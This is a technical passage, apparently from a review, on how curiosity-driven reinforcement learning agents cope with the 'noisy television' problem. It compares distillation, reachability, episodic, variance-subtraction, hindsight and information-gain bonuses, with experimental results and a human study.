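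Burda and colleagues tested this by changing only the prediction problem. The comparison agent's predictor received the current observation and action and had to predict the target's output for the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended with an average of 400 points, against 8,152 with distillation. It settled into moving back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions kept its bonus high at the boundary. With distillation, the boundary lost its bonus as both rooms became familiar. In Private Eye, the comparison agent behaved similarly and scored 33, against 8,666 with distillation.

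Distillation does not stop new random pictures from attracting the agent. Every picture on the static screen is new to the predictor, so the error stays up until the predictor can copy the target on static in general. Burda and colleagues discuss the opposite worry, that a powerful enough training method would find a perfect copy of the target and so remove the bonus everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Their experiment with digits suggests that ordinary training does not generalise that far. But the less a predictor generalises, the longer the screen keeps its bonus, so a designer can't avoid both problems just by reducing generalisation.

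### Counting steps instead of pictures

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) defined novelty by the effort needed to reach an observation. Their agent receives a bonus only for observations more than a few steps from those it remembers. Pressing a button on a remote control produces a new picture but no bonus, because the picture is only one step from the previous one.

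The agent starts each episode with an empty memory, which holds up to 200 observations. A network compares the current observation with each one in memory and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that few steps separate the two. The network learns this from the agent's own recordings: pairs of observations at most five actions apart serve as examples of "near", and pairs much further apart as examples of "far". The agent combines the comparisons into one similarity score $C$ by taking the 90th percentile, since with the maximum a single faulty comparison could decide the result. The bonus is

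$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\beta$ is 0.5 in episodes of fixed length. An observation close to the remembered ones therefore earns a negative bonus. The agent stores an observation only if its bonus is positive. If it stored everything, the previous step would always be in memory, and nothing would ever count as novel.

*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) gives a second reason why a television loses its bonus. If the television has a limited number of channels, all the shows are eventually in memory, even though their order remains unpredictable.

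The main experiments used randomly generated 3D mazes, hundreds for training and hundreds of others for testing. Each time the agent reached a goal, it earned 10 points and restarted elsewhere in the maze. Savinov and colleagues compared their bonus with three baselines: the same learning algorithm without a bonus, the inverse dynamics bonus of Pathak and colleagues, and a "Grid Oracle" that rewarded the agent for each new patch of floor. The oracle used the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods did not have.

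One of the standard actions in these mazes, firing a gadget that marks the walls, acted as a kind of noisy television. The agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. When Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward, this agent covered less ground than one with no bonus, scoring 72 against 191 on the oracle's measure. The agent with the reachability bonus scored 475. Without the firing action, the prediction-error agent still scored only 87. After watching videos, the researchers suspected that it stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole view.

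They then deliberately added a television that covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In three versions, a special action switched the television to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs. In a fourth, the television showed new noise at every step whatever the agent did, and in a fifth, the noise changed only when the agent used the special action. The table gives the average score over 30 runs in the harder of the two mazes they tested this way.

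| Bonus | No television | 3 photos | 10 photos | 30 photos | Constant noise | Noise on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Reachability, network trained along with the agent | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
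| Grid Oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

The reachability bonus beat prediction error in every version, but the television still lowered its scores substantially. With 30 photographs, the version trained beforehand scored barely more than no bonus. Attraction to the television may not explain the whole loss. The oracle's bonus depends only on coordinates, so no picture can raise it, yet its score still fell by about a third, presumably because the television hides part of the view and makes the maze harder to navigate. With constant noise, the agent whose network trained alongside it also lost about a third, so the noise may not have attracted it at all. With noise on demand, that agent lost more than two thirds.

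This gap probably arises from how the network learns what "near" means. Constant noise differs between any two observations, whether near or far, so it doesn't help the network judge distance. Noise on demand stays the same until the agent presses the button. Two observations with the same pattern are therefore almost certainly close in time, and the network can learn to treat a changed pattern as a sign of distance. Each press then makes the agent appear to have travelled. The drop when the number of photographs rises from 3 to 30 also fits this explanation, because a press is then less likely to bring back one already in memory. If the network measured steps perfectly, the number of photographs would not matter. Savinov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the bonus depends heavily on the network's training data. When the network was trained in a single room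 with unchanging walls, the agent's coverage of the maze fell from 475 to 43.

### Bonuses that start afresh in every episode

Savinov's agent clears its memory at the end of each episode, so its bonus is episodic. A global bonus compares each state with everything the agent has seen since training began. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compared the two in a task where the map can change between episodes. The agent with the global bonus performed almost perfectly on a single map but steadily worse as the number of maps grew. The agent with the episodic bonus continued to do well even when no map repeated.

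In the test world, an agent that receives a bonus for each picture it has not yet seen in the current episode is rewarded for both faces of the coin again in every episode. The static screen is worse, since every look brings an unseen picture. Comparing pictures by similarity helps only once the memory contains enough varied examples. Hou and colleagues point out that the memory is sparse during early exploration, so these methods tend to give high rewards to random or uninformative states and waste many samples there.

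Two later bonuses reduce the problem in different ways. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives the formulas for both. The first, E3B, turns each observation into a vector of inverse dynamics features $\phi(o_t)$ and measures how unusual that vector is compared with the earlier ones in the episode:

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\phi(o_t), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i\le t}\phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top + \lambda I$$

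Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. If the agent has already seen the same unit vector $n$ times, the bonus is $1/(n+\lambda)$, or about $1/n$. If the vectors instead point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the bonus after many observations is about $d/n$. The bonus for noise therefore also falls, but roughly $d$ times more slowly than for a fixed picture. Inverse dynamics features still encode noise that the agent's own actions trigger. The slow decline also starts again in the next episode.

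The second, NovelD, uses the distillation error $w$ as a global measure of novelty. It rewards the agent only for an increase in novelty from one observation to the next, and only if the new observation is a first in the episode:

$$b_t = \max\big(w(o_{t+1}) - w(o_t),\, 0\big)\times \mathbb{1}[\text{first visit to } o_{t+1} \text{ this episode}]$$

Two pictures of static are about equally novel, so an agent that keeps watching gains little. But the formula ignores decreases in novelty, so the agent could turn to a familiar wall, lose nothing, and turn back to the screen for another increase. The first-visit condition, which would normally prevent this cycle, fails here because the screen shows a new picture each time.

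### Are people drawn to random states?

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a version of the noisy television for people. Participants moved through a network of images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Six images formed a path to a goal. At each image on the path, one disk led a step closer to the goal and another led to one of two detour images, from which participants had to return to the start. At the fourth image, the third disk led to one of 50 other images at random. From each of those, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

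Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the researchers had arranged the network so that each participant would in practice keep finding the same one. Those who kept finding 2 francs had good reason to go on searching, while those who found 4 francs had none. The researchers analysed 57 of the 63 recruits: 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

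During the first search, people learned to avoid the detours, but they spent more time among the random images in the second half than in the first. In the later searches, the 2-franc group spent the most time there, and its searches did not get shorter from the second to the fifth. Some participants in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random images, although they had already found the best goal. Confusion about the layout is an unlikely explanation, since 30 of the 57 participants could draw the entire path afterwards.

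The researchers then fitted four learning algorithms to the choices. Three added a reward for novelty, surprise or information gain (how much an observation changes the learner's estimates) to the money, and the fourth used only the money. They fitted each algorithm to two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the choices of the rest. The novelty algorithm predicted best in all three groups, and the information-gain algorithm came second. By the fifth search, the novelty algorithm predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

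With only 50 random images, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ would eventually fade. The fitted model used a different definition:

$$\text{novelty}(s) = -\log p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is approximately the share of all past visits that went to state $s$. This depends on relative familiarity and need not run out. If a person spends half of the time among the 50 random images and half on the six images of the path, each random image accounts for 1% of visits and has a novelty of about 4.6, while each path image has about 2.5. These values stay the same however long the person continues, so the random images remain more rewarding.

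*Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, an earlier poster on the 2-franc group by Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023), stated that the behaviour did not fit agents driven by surprise or information gain. The 2025 paper qualifies this, reporting that after fitting, those agents also reproduced several of the broad patterns, though novelty-driven agents matched the finer statistics better. The model has 27 free parameters, and the researchers regard it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think.

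The clearest evidence of people exploring without a reason comes from the 4-franc group, which is also the smallest. Three of its members, and one from the 3-franc group, took more than three times their group's average number of actions. The researchers interpreted this as inattention and excluded them. If those people were clicking through the random images, the published figures understate how much the images attracted people.

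## Subtracting the noise from the prediction error

Counting visits and random network distillation avoid some noise because they don't involve predicting the consequences of the agent's actions, but their bonus therefore no longer measures how well the agent understands those consequences. Two later methods keep the forward model and try to remove the part of its error that learning can't reduce. One estimates that part and subtracts it. The other gives the model a description of what happened by chance and counts only the error that remains.

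### Predicting the size of the noise

An agent observes only its total prediction error, not how much of it comes from noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues therefore built the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, which estimates the noise separately.

Its forward model is a network with two outputs. One is the usual prediction $\hat o_{t+1}$. The other is a predicted variance $\hat\sigma_j^2$ for each pixel $j$, meaning how far the network expects that pixel to stray from the prediction. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

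$$r_t^i = \left\|o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1}\right\|^2 - \eta\sum_j \hat\sigma_j^2$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how much the agent subtracts. Both outputs depend on the current observation and the action, so the network can learn that pressing a remote control produces noise while opening a door does not.

Nobody supplies the correct variances, so the network has to learn them from its own errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a training method by Kendall and Gal that treats each pixel as a draw from a bell curve with the predicted mean and variance. Under that curve, the probability density of a pixel value $o$ is

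$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\hat\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(o-\hat o)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}\right)$$

Training makes the observed values as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of this density. Dropping the constant and doubling the rest gives the loss for one pixel:

$$L = \frac{(o-\hat o)^2}{\hat\sigma^2} + \lambda\log\hat\sigma^2$$

The derivation gives $\lambda = 1$, but the researchers made it adjustable. The first term lets the network reduce the cost of a large error by predicting a large variance, and the second term charges it for doing so. If the average squared error at some transition is $E$, setting the derivative with respect to $\hat\sigma^2$ to zero gives

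$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{E}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the predicted variance settles at the average squared error. For the coin in the test world, this is 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus tends to $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. At the static screen it tends to $50 - 50 = 0$. The method works for the coin even though a bell curve describes a coin poorly, because the bonus uses only the variance, and the loss yields the correct variance for any distribution where it is finite.

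For other settings, the long-run bonus at a source of pure noise is $E(1 - \eta/\lambda)$. If $\eta$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the noise still attracts the agent, but less strongly. If $\eta$ is larger, the agent loses reward for watching noise.

### How the mapping agent performed

In the test with handwritten digits, where a 1 is followed by a random digit and a 0 by an exact copy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the new bonus became equally small for both kinds of pair. In MiniGrid, the mapping agent visited almost as many states with the noise action as without it. Random network distillation, which many had thought immune to such noise, did well without it but badly with it. An ensemble, which rewards the agent when several models disagree, coped with the noise.

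Results in video games were more mixed. With the action that shows random photographs, the mapping agent did far better in Space Invaders and Super Mario Bros. than an agent using the plain pixel error. Distillation and the ensemble were also vulnerable to the photographs. When every pixel had a random brightness instead, only the mapping agent avoided a collapse. Without added noise, however, it did no better than the plain pixel error, and worse than both distillation and inverse dynamics features.

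The researchers also varied the two weights. The table shows their results and adds the share of the noise that should remain in the bonus, $1 - \eta/\lambda$. The Mario figures are the greatest distance reached, and the MiniGrid figures are the number of new states.

| Environment | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Share of noise left | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
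| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |

The Mario results match the formula. The noise action hurt the agent only in the two settings that leave a positive share of the noise in the bonus. Without noise, the agent got by far the farthest in the setting that leaves the largest share, so a designer who tuned the weights in a noise-free environment would have picked the setting that does worst when noise is present.

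In MiniGrid, the theoretically correct setting failed, with 5 new states instead of 85. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think that MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network slow to predict uncertainty, and they recommend a small $\lambda$ to compensate. Another possible cause is that they clipped the bonus at zero in MiniGrid to correct for overestimates of the variance. Noise usually makes the error larger than the predicted variance on some steps and smaller on others. Clipping removes the negative rewards and keeps the positive ones, so an agent with $\eta = \lambda$ would still earn a positive average reward from noise.

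In Bank Heist, the Atari game where leaving the maze moves the banks, the police don't chase a car that robs no banks. The mapping agent that predicted pixels unexpectedly learned to exploit this, driving around undisturbed in extremely long episodes. It covered the maze well in two of its five training runs and extremely well in two others, but stopped exploring in the fifth. A version with inverse dynamics features also avoided the trap, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that it scored poorly.

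### Errors that are not noise

The result $\hat\sigma^2 = E/\lambda$ also shows the method's main weakness. $E$ is the average squared error, whatever its cause. If the network is too small to learn a pattern, the predicted variance rises to match the error and the bonus disappears. That is useful, because the agent doesn't stay in front of something it can't learn. But the bonus can also disappear for a pattern that the network could learn slowly, if the predicted variance rises to match the error before the prediction improves.

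The lamp poses a more basic problem. Before the agent first looks, both values are equally likely, so a correct forecast would be 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. Subtracting that variance would leave no bonus for an object the agent knows nothing about. The agent gets a bonus for new things only if the network underestimates its error on them, which an untrained network may or may not do. At the trapdoor, too, the bonus depends on the variance the network predicts for a room it has never seen, and the formula doesn't account for whether the agent can get back.

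Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean subtraction, and that variance estimates may become less reliable as the agent moves further into unfamiliar states. They found that some randomness in the policy, along with clipping in MiniGrid, made up for misleading rewards in practice.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2023) avoids estimating the size of the noise, and gives the example of a bet on a hidden die roll. A player bets on a six and learns that she has lost. She couldn't have predicted this, but she can now infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which makes her loss certain under the rules. Someone who didn't know the rules could neither make this inference nor use it. A good test of understanding is therefore whether the outcome makes sense once the chance event is known.

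To turn this into a reward, Jarrett and colleagues write each transition as a fixed rule with a random input:

$$o_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, z_{t+1})$$

Here $z$ contains everything that chance decided. Any environment can be written so that $z$ doesn't depend on the state or the action. For example, $z$ can be a random number between 0 and 1, and a coin that favours heads 70% of the time lands heads whenever $z$ is below 0.7.

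The agent knows neither the rule nor $z$, so it trains three networks.

1. The generator receives the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a guess at $z$.
2. The reconstructor receives the state, the action and this guess, and tries to reproduce the outcome. The reconstruction loss is its squared error, $\|o_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\|^2$.
3. The critic checks whether $z$ contains information about the state and action. It receives a state, an action and 32 candidates for $z$, of which one belongs to that transition and the others come from elsewhere in the data.

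The critic is necessary because the generator sees the outcome and could copy it into $z$. The reconstructor would then make no errors, so the bonus would be zero everywhere and the agent would have no reason to explore. Requiring $z$ to be independent of the state and action prevents this, because $z$ then can't contain anything predictable from them and the reconstructor has to learn it.

The ideal independence loss is

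$$\log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}$$

which averages to zero if the state and action reveal nothing about $z$. The agent can't compute these probabilities, so it uses the critic's scores $g$ instead:

$$\log\frac{e^{g(s_t,a_t,z_{t+1})}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g(s_t,a_t,z^{k})}}$$

The sum runs over all $K$ candidates, including the real one. If the critic can't distinguish the real $z$ from the others, the loss is zero, and with 32 candidates it cannot exceed 5 bits. Training adjusts the critic to raise the loss and the generator to lower it. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, on average, the critic never overstates the true dependence, and that the best possible critic's estimate converges to the true value as the number of candidates grows without limit.

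The agent's bonus is the reconstruction loss, divided by a constant, plus the critic's loss. With the ideal independence loss and a small enough constant, the bonus is never less than the gap between the true probabilities and the model's. It also falls to zero once the networks are perfect, provided they can represent the environment. Ordinary prediction error has only the first property. In practice, the critic's loss stayed close to zero, so nearly all of the bonus came from the reconstruction loss.

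### A coin and a lamp in hindsight

Suppose an agent looks at the coin half the time and at the lamp, which is on, the other half. It records heads and "on" as 1, and tails and "off" as 0. If the generator copies every outcome into $z$, then $z$ is always 1 at the lamp but only half the time at the coin. A critic can use this difference to guess which object the agent looked at. On average, $z$ carries 0.31 bits of information about the object, and training pushes the generator to remove this dependence.

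It can do so by copying the coin's face but outputting a random bit at the lamp, which gives $z$ the same distribution at both objects. The reconstructor can predict the coin's face from $z$ and soon makes no errors, so the coin's bonus disappears. At the lamp, $z$ is no help, so the bonus remains until the reconstructor learns that the lamp is on.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, copying the face would again reveal which object the agent was looking at. The generator needs its own randomness, so it can draw a number below 0.7 after heads and above 0.7 after tails. Over many flips, $z$ is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reconstructor has to learn the 0.7 boundary, so the agent still gets a bonus for learning the coin's bias.

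### Tests of the hindsight bonus

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curious agent that predicts learned features of future observations. Their first test used a small maze with four moving blocks and a marker behind each. The agent saw only the five-by-five square of cells around it and received no task reward. The researchers ran each setting three times.

| Noise | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | BYOL-Explore with hindsight |
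|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four, then lost interest | Reached all four |
| Blocks move at random | Rarely got past the first two | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels cover a quarter of frames | Did worse | Did worse | Adapted slowly, then did as well as without noise |
| Random pixels appear when the agent does nothing | Chose the noise endlessly | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

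In Montezuma's Revenge, sticky actions stopped BYOL-Explore almost immediately when it had only its curiosity bonus. With hindsight added, the agent discovered most of the rooms, but still about 25% fewer than in the game without sticky actions, and its score per episode was about 75% lower. Jarrett and colleagues point out that repeated actions also make the game harder to survive, which no curiosity bonus can change. Without sticky actions, the agent with hindsight explored as well as the original. Hindsight also improved most results in a test on ten difficult Atari games, but with only one run per game.

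The evidence from Bank Heist is harder to interpret. The agent with hindsight scored far better than BYOL-Explore, and the researchers treated the score as a sign of exploration because, they argue, an agent has to rob banks to refuel and reach new mazes. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that a trapped agent could score well in this game, and that their best explorers robbed no banks. Measuring how much of the maze the car covered would have shown whether the higher score reflected exploration.

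Jarrett and colleagues also checked whether the generator was simply copying the outcome into $z$. They added a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of the screen, whose distribution of greys depended on the agent's last action. A network that received only the state and action could reproduce the game but not the strip, and adding $z$ let it reproduce both. A network that received only $z$ reproduced neither well, so $z$ did not simply contain the outcome. In Montezuma's Revenge, some information did leak into $z$, although the critic limited the leak.

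### What each method assumes about the noise

The mapping agent needs to learn only how large the noise is, but the hindsight agent has to describe the noise itself, because the reconstructor can't reproduce a random picture unless $z$ specifies it. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers for $z$ in every experiment. They warn that too few would leave some noise in the bonus, while too many could slow learning, and the right number is rarely known in advance.

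On the other hand, hindsight works with any kind of features and needs no estimate of variance. Jarrett and colleagues list the mapping agent as robust to the same types of noise but did not test it, so their results don't show which method works better.

The catalogue would probably mislead both agents. After many pages, the mapping agent's network may learn that its first prediction for any new page misses by 0.5. It would then predict a variance of 0.25 for unread pages, and their bonus would drop to zero. In the hindsight agent, the generator can copy a new page's bit into $z$. The critic can't detect this unless it has already learned which bit belongs to that page. Either agent could therefore treat a thousand learnable facts as random noise. Neither paper tests such a case.

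### Can networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Work on other kinds of neural networks gives reason to doubt that noise can be reliably separated from reducible uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment with an ensemble trained on the ImageNet-1k photo collection. The usual formula splits the ensemble's uncertainty into an irreducible part (the average entropy of the members' predictions) and a reducible part (their disagreement). The two estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice they measured the same thing. The irreducible estimates also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the reducible ones, although this task should depend on reducible uncertainty.

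The same paper cites Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), who found that networks gave unreliable estimates of irreducible uncertainty on data unlike their training data. This was especially true when the networks predicted numerical values, where they predicted a constant variance. The finding matters for the mapping agent because predicting pixels is a task of this kind, and a curious agent spends much of its time among unfamiliar observations. If the predicted variance is too high, the agent may lose its bonus for a new place before learning anything about it.

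*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty more successfully, in classifiers that first identify human-readable concepts. The estimate of reducible uncertainty tracked the model's mistakes, while the estimate of irreducible uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. However, the irreducible estimate matched disagreement among human labellers only when the data recorded that disagreement. A curious agent has no such labels, but it could gather similar evidence by repeating an action in the same state and comparing the outcomes, though only where the environment lets it return to that state.

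## Information gain as reward

The mapping agent has trouble with the lamp because a single number, the predicted variance, covers both what the agent hasn't learned yet and what it can never learn. A Bayesian agent separates the two. It holds explicit beliefs about how the world works, uses them to predict what it will see, and receives a bonus when an observation changes those beliefs.

### Measuring a change in belief

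Let $\theta$ stand for one hypothesis about how the environment behaves. For the coin in the test world, each possible bias is a hypothesis. The agent starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, the probability it gives to each hypothesis, and its forecast $p(o)$ is the average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by the prior. After it observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid o) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta)}{p(o)}$$

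The information gain is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

$$\text{IG}(o) = \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid o)\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

It is zero when the observation leaves the agent's beliefs as they were, and positive otherwise.

Some researchers instead reward the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two measures have the same average over the observations the agent expects, but they can differ for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and then sees something nine times as likely under the other. It now considers them equally likely. The divergence between its old and new beliefs is 0.74 bits, but the entropy has risen by 0.53 bits. An agent rewarded for falling entropy would therefore lose reward for discovering that it had been overconfident.

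To choose an action, the agent needs to know how much it can expect to learn. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior equals $p(o\mid\theta)/p(o)$. Substituting this and averaging over hypotheses and observations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IG}] = H\big[p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[H\big[p(o\mid\theta)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's forecast. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. Noise adds equally to both terms, so it cancels. Observing a coin the agent already knows to be fair has an expected gain of $1 - 1 = 0$ bits, while observing the lamp has an expected gain of $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

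The coin in the test world falls in between. The agent's forecast for the first flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the bias, the entropy would average 0.72 bits over the biases it considers possible, so it expects to gain 0.28 bits of information about the bias from the flip.

| Object | Expected gain at the first look | Expected gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 bit | 0 |
| Coin | 0.28 bits | About 0.007 bits after 100 looks, and still falling |
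| Static screen | 0, if the agent is certain that the images are pure noise | 0 |
| Catalogue | 1 bit | 1 bit for each unread page, 0 for a page already read |
| Trapdoor | Depends on the agent's prior beliefs about the room | Depends on what is left to learn there |

Prediction error gave the lamp and the coin the same bonus at the first look, but information gain distinguishes them before the agent has looked at either. The agent can always learn a little more about the coin's bias, since no number of flips determines it exactly, but the total information gained grows very slowly. A hundred flips yield about 2.7 bits, and a million yield about 9.4.

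The static screen's information gain of zero depends on the agent's prior. If the agent thinks each of the 200 pixels might have its own unknown bias, the screen is like 200 coins. The first look yields about 56 bits, and the screen keeps yielding more than the lamp for roughly 140 looks. An ideal information seeker can therefore spend a long time watching noise before learning that it is noise, although it eventually leaves.

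The beliefs also have to be about something that stays fixed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for what it learns about the current state of the world, rather than the rules the world follows. Each throw of a fair die produces a new state, which the agent learns by looking at the die. The agent earns $\ln 6$ nats (about 2.6 bits) per throw forever, a problem the paper calls "camping on a toy". An agent rewarded for learning the rules of the die would eventually have nothing left to learn.

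### Three agents that seek knowledge

The theory of such agents grew out of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight in its prior, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward. It can't run on any computer, but it lets researchers study what an agent with unlimited computation would do. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaced AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so the agent no longer needs a teacher to define a task.

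Two versions of this agent seek improbable observations. If $\xi$ is the probability that the agent's weighted mixture of hypotheses assigned to what it has observed, the rewards are:

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi, \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log\xi$$

The Square and Shannon agents are named after their average rewards, with each reward weighted by its probability. This average is a sum of squares for the Square agent and Shannon's entropy for the Shannon agent.

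Both rewards work in deterministic worlds, where every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of either 0 or 1. If the agent gave an observation a probability of 1/8, seeing it rules out hypotheses with 7/8 of the total weight. The weights of the remaining hypotheses grow by a factor of eight, so the information gain is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, equal to the observation's surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that, in deterministic computable worlds, entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both become optimal in the long run by their own measures.

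In a random world, an improbable observation may not rule out any hypothesis. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore introduced a third version, the Kullback-Leibler agent, named after the divergence used above. It earns reward only when its beliefs change. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. They also claim that it avoids inescapable traps.

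### Hooked on noise

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser and compares them in small mazes. In a demonstration called "Hooked on Noise", a tile next to the starting position shows a random symbol at every step. There are so many possible symbols that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stop exploring and watch the tile constantly. The Kullback-Leibler agent explores the maze normally, because a random symbol doesn't change its beliefs.

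Aslanides designed this world to defeat the first two agents, so it shows that they can fail but not how often they would. His other experiment used a less contrived source of noise, a tile that dispenses a reward 75% of the time. The maze was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, and each agent planned six steps ahead. In one condition, the agent knew the layout and was unsure only where the dispenser was. In the other, it had separate beliefs about what each tile contained. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

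| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Separate beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, finding it gave an agent a complete model of the environment. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed on the dispenser, whose payouts were the only remaining source of randomness. The Kullback-Leibler agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and reached some new tiles. Its lead in this condition is therefore partly due to random walking rather than curiosity.

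The much larger gap in the second condition also has more than one cause. The Shannon agent's reward has no upper limit, because $-\log\xi$ keeps growing as $\xi$ approaches zero. Aslanides explains that the planner needs to know the range of possible rewards in advance, and that a bad guess makes it pursue less and less probable events. He thinks the Square agent did better because its reward is bounded. The 12-point gap between the Kullback-Leibler and Square agents is therefore better evidence about the effect of noise than the 26-point gap between the Kullback-Leibler and Shannon agents.

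### Information gain in a neural network

These agents can list their hypotheses and update each one, but a neural network has far too many possible weight settings for that. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight in the forward model. A mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight then describe the whole distribution, and the divergence between two such distributions has a simple formula.

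The agent computes its bonus as follows:

1. It takes an action and observes the next state.
2. It estimates how the means and standard deviations would change if it updated its beliefs on this transition alone. A single optimisation step is enough for this estimate.
3. It calculates the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones.
4. It divides the result by a typical value from recent episodes, multiplies it by a weight $\eta$, and adds it to the task reward.

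The network itself trains at regular intervals on a random sample of stored transitions.

If the mean of one weight moves by $\delta$ while its standard deviation stays at $\sigma$, that weight adds $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats to the bonus. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005 nats, but the same shift adds 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is ten times smaller. An observation therefore produces a large bonus if it moves weights that already had small standard deviations.

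Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks that gave a reward only for reaching a goal, such as driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright or making a simulated cheetah run five units forward. They ran each task with 10 random seeds. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never did, and those given a bonus for squared prediction error also did poorly. In a harder task, a robot had to learn to swim before it could earn any reward for collecting apples and avoiding bombs. Earlier methods with simple random exploration had made no progress on this task, but an agent using VIME learned coordinated swimming movements.

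None of these tasks included a distracting source of noise, so the results do not show that VIME would ignore a television. They do show that agents rewarded for information gain can find sparse rewards that agents rewarded for prediction error miss.

The division in step 4 also weakens the theoretical case. True information gain fades as the agent learns, but dividing by a typical recent value brings the bonus back to about 1, even when all recent values are small. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the variation between observations disappears once the model has learned everything. A constant bonus indeed gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another in an episode of fixed length. But relative differences can remain while all the gains shrink, and the division preserves them. For example, the next flip of a coin already flipped 100 times yields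 about ten times as much information as the next flip of one already flipped 1,000 times, although both amounts are tiny.

*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies the same bonus to a forward model of compressed observations, which may need only a smaller network.

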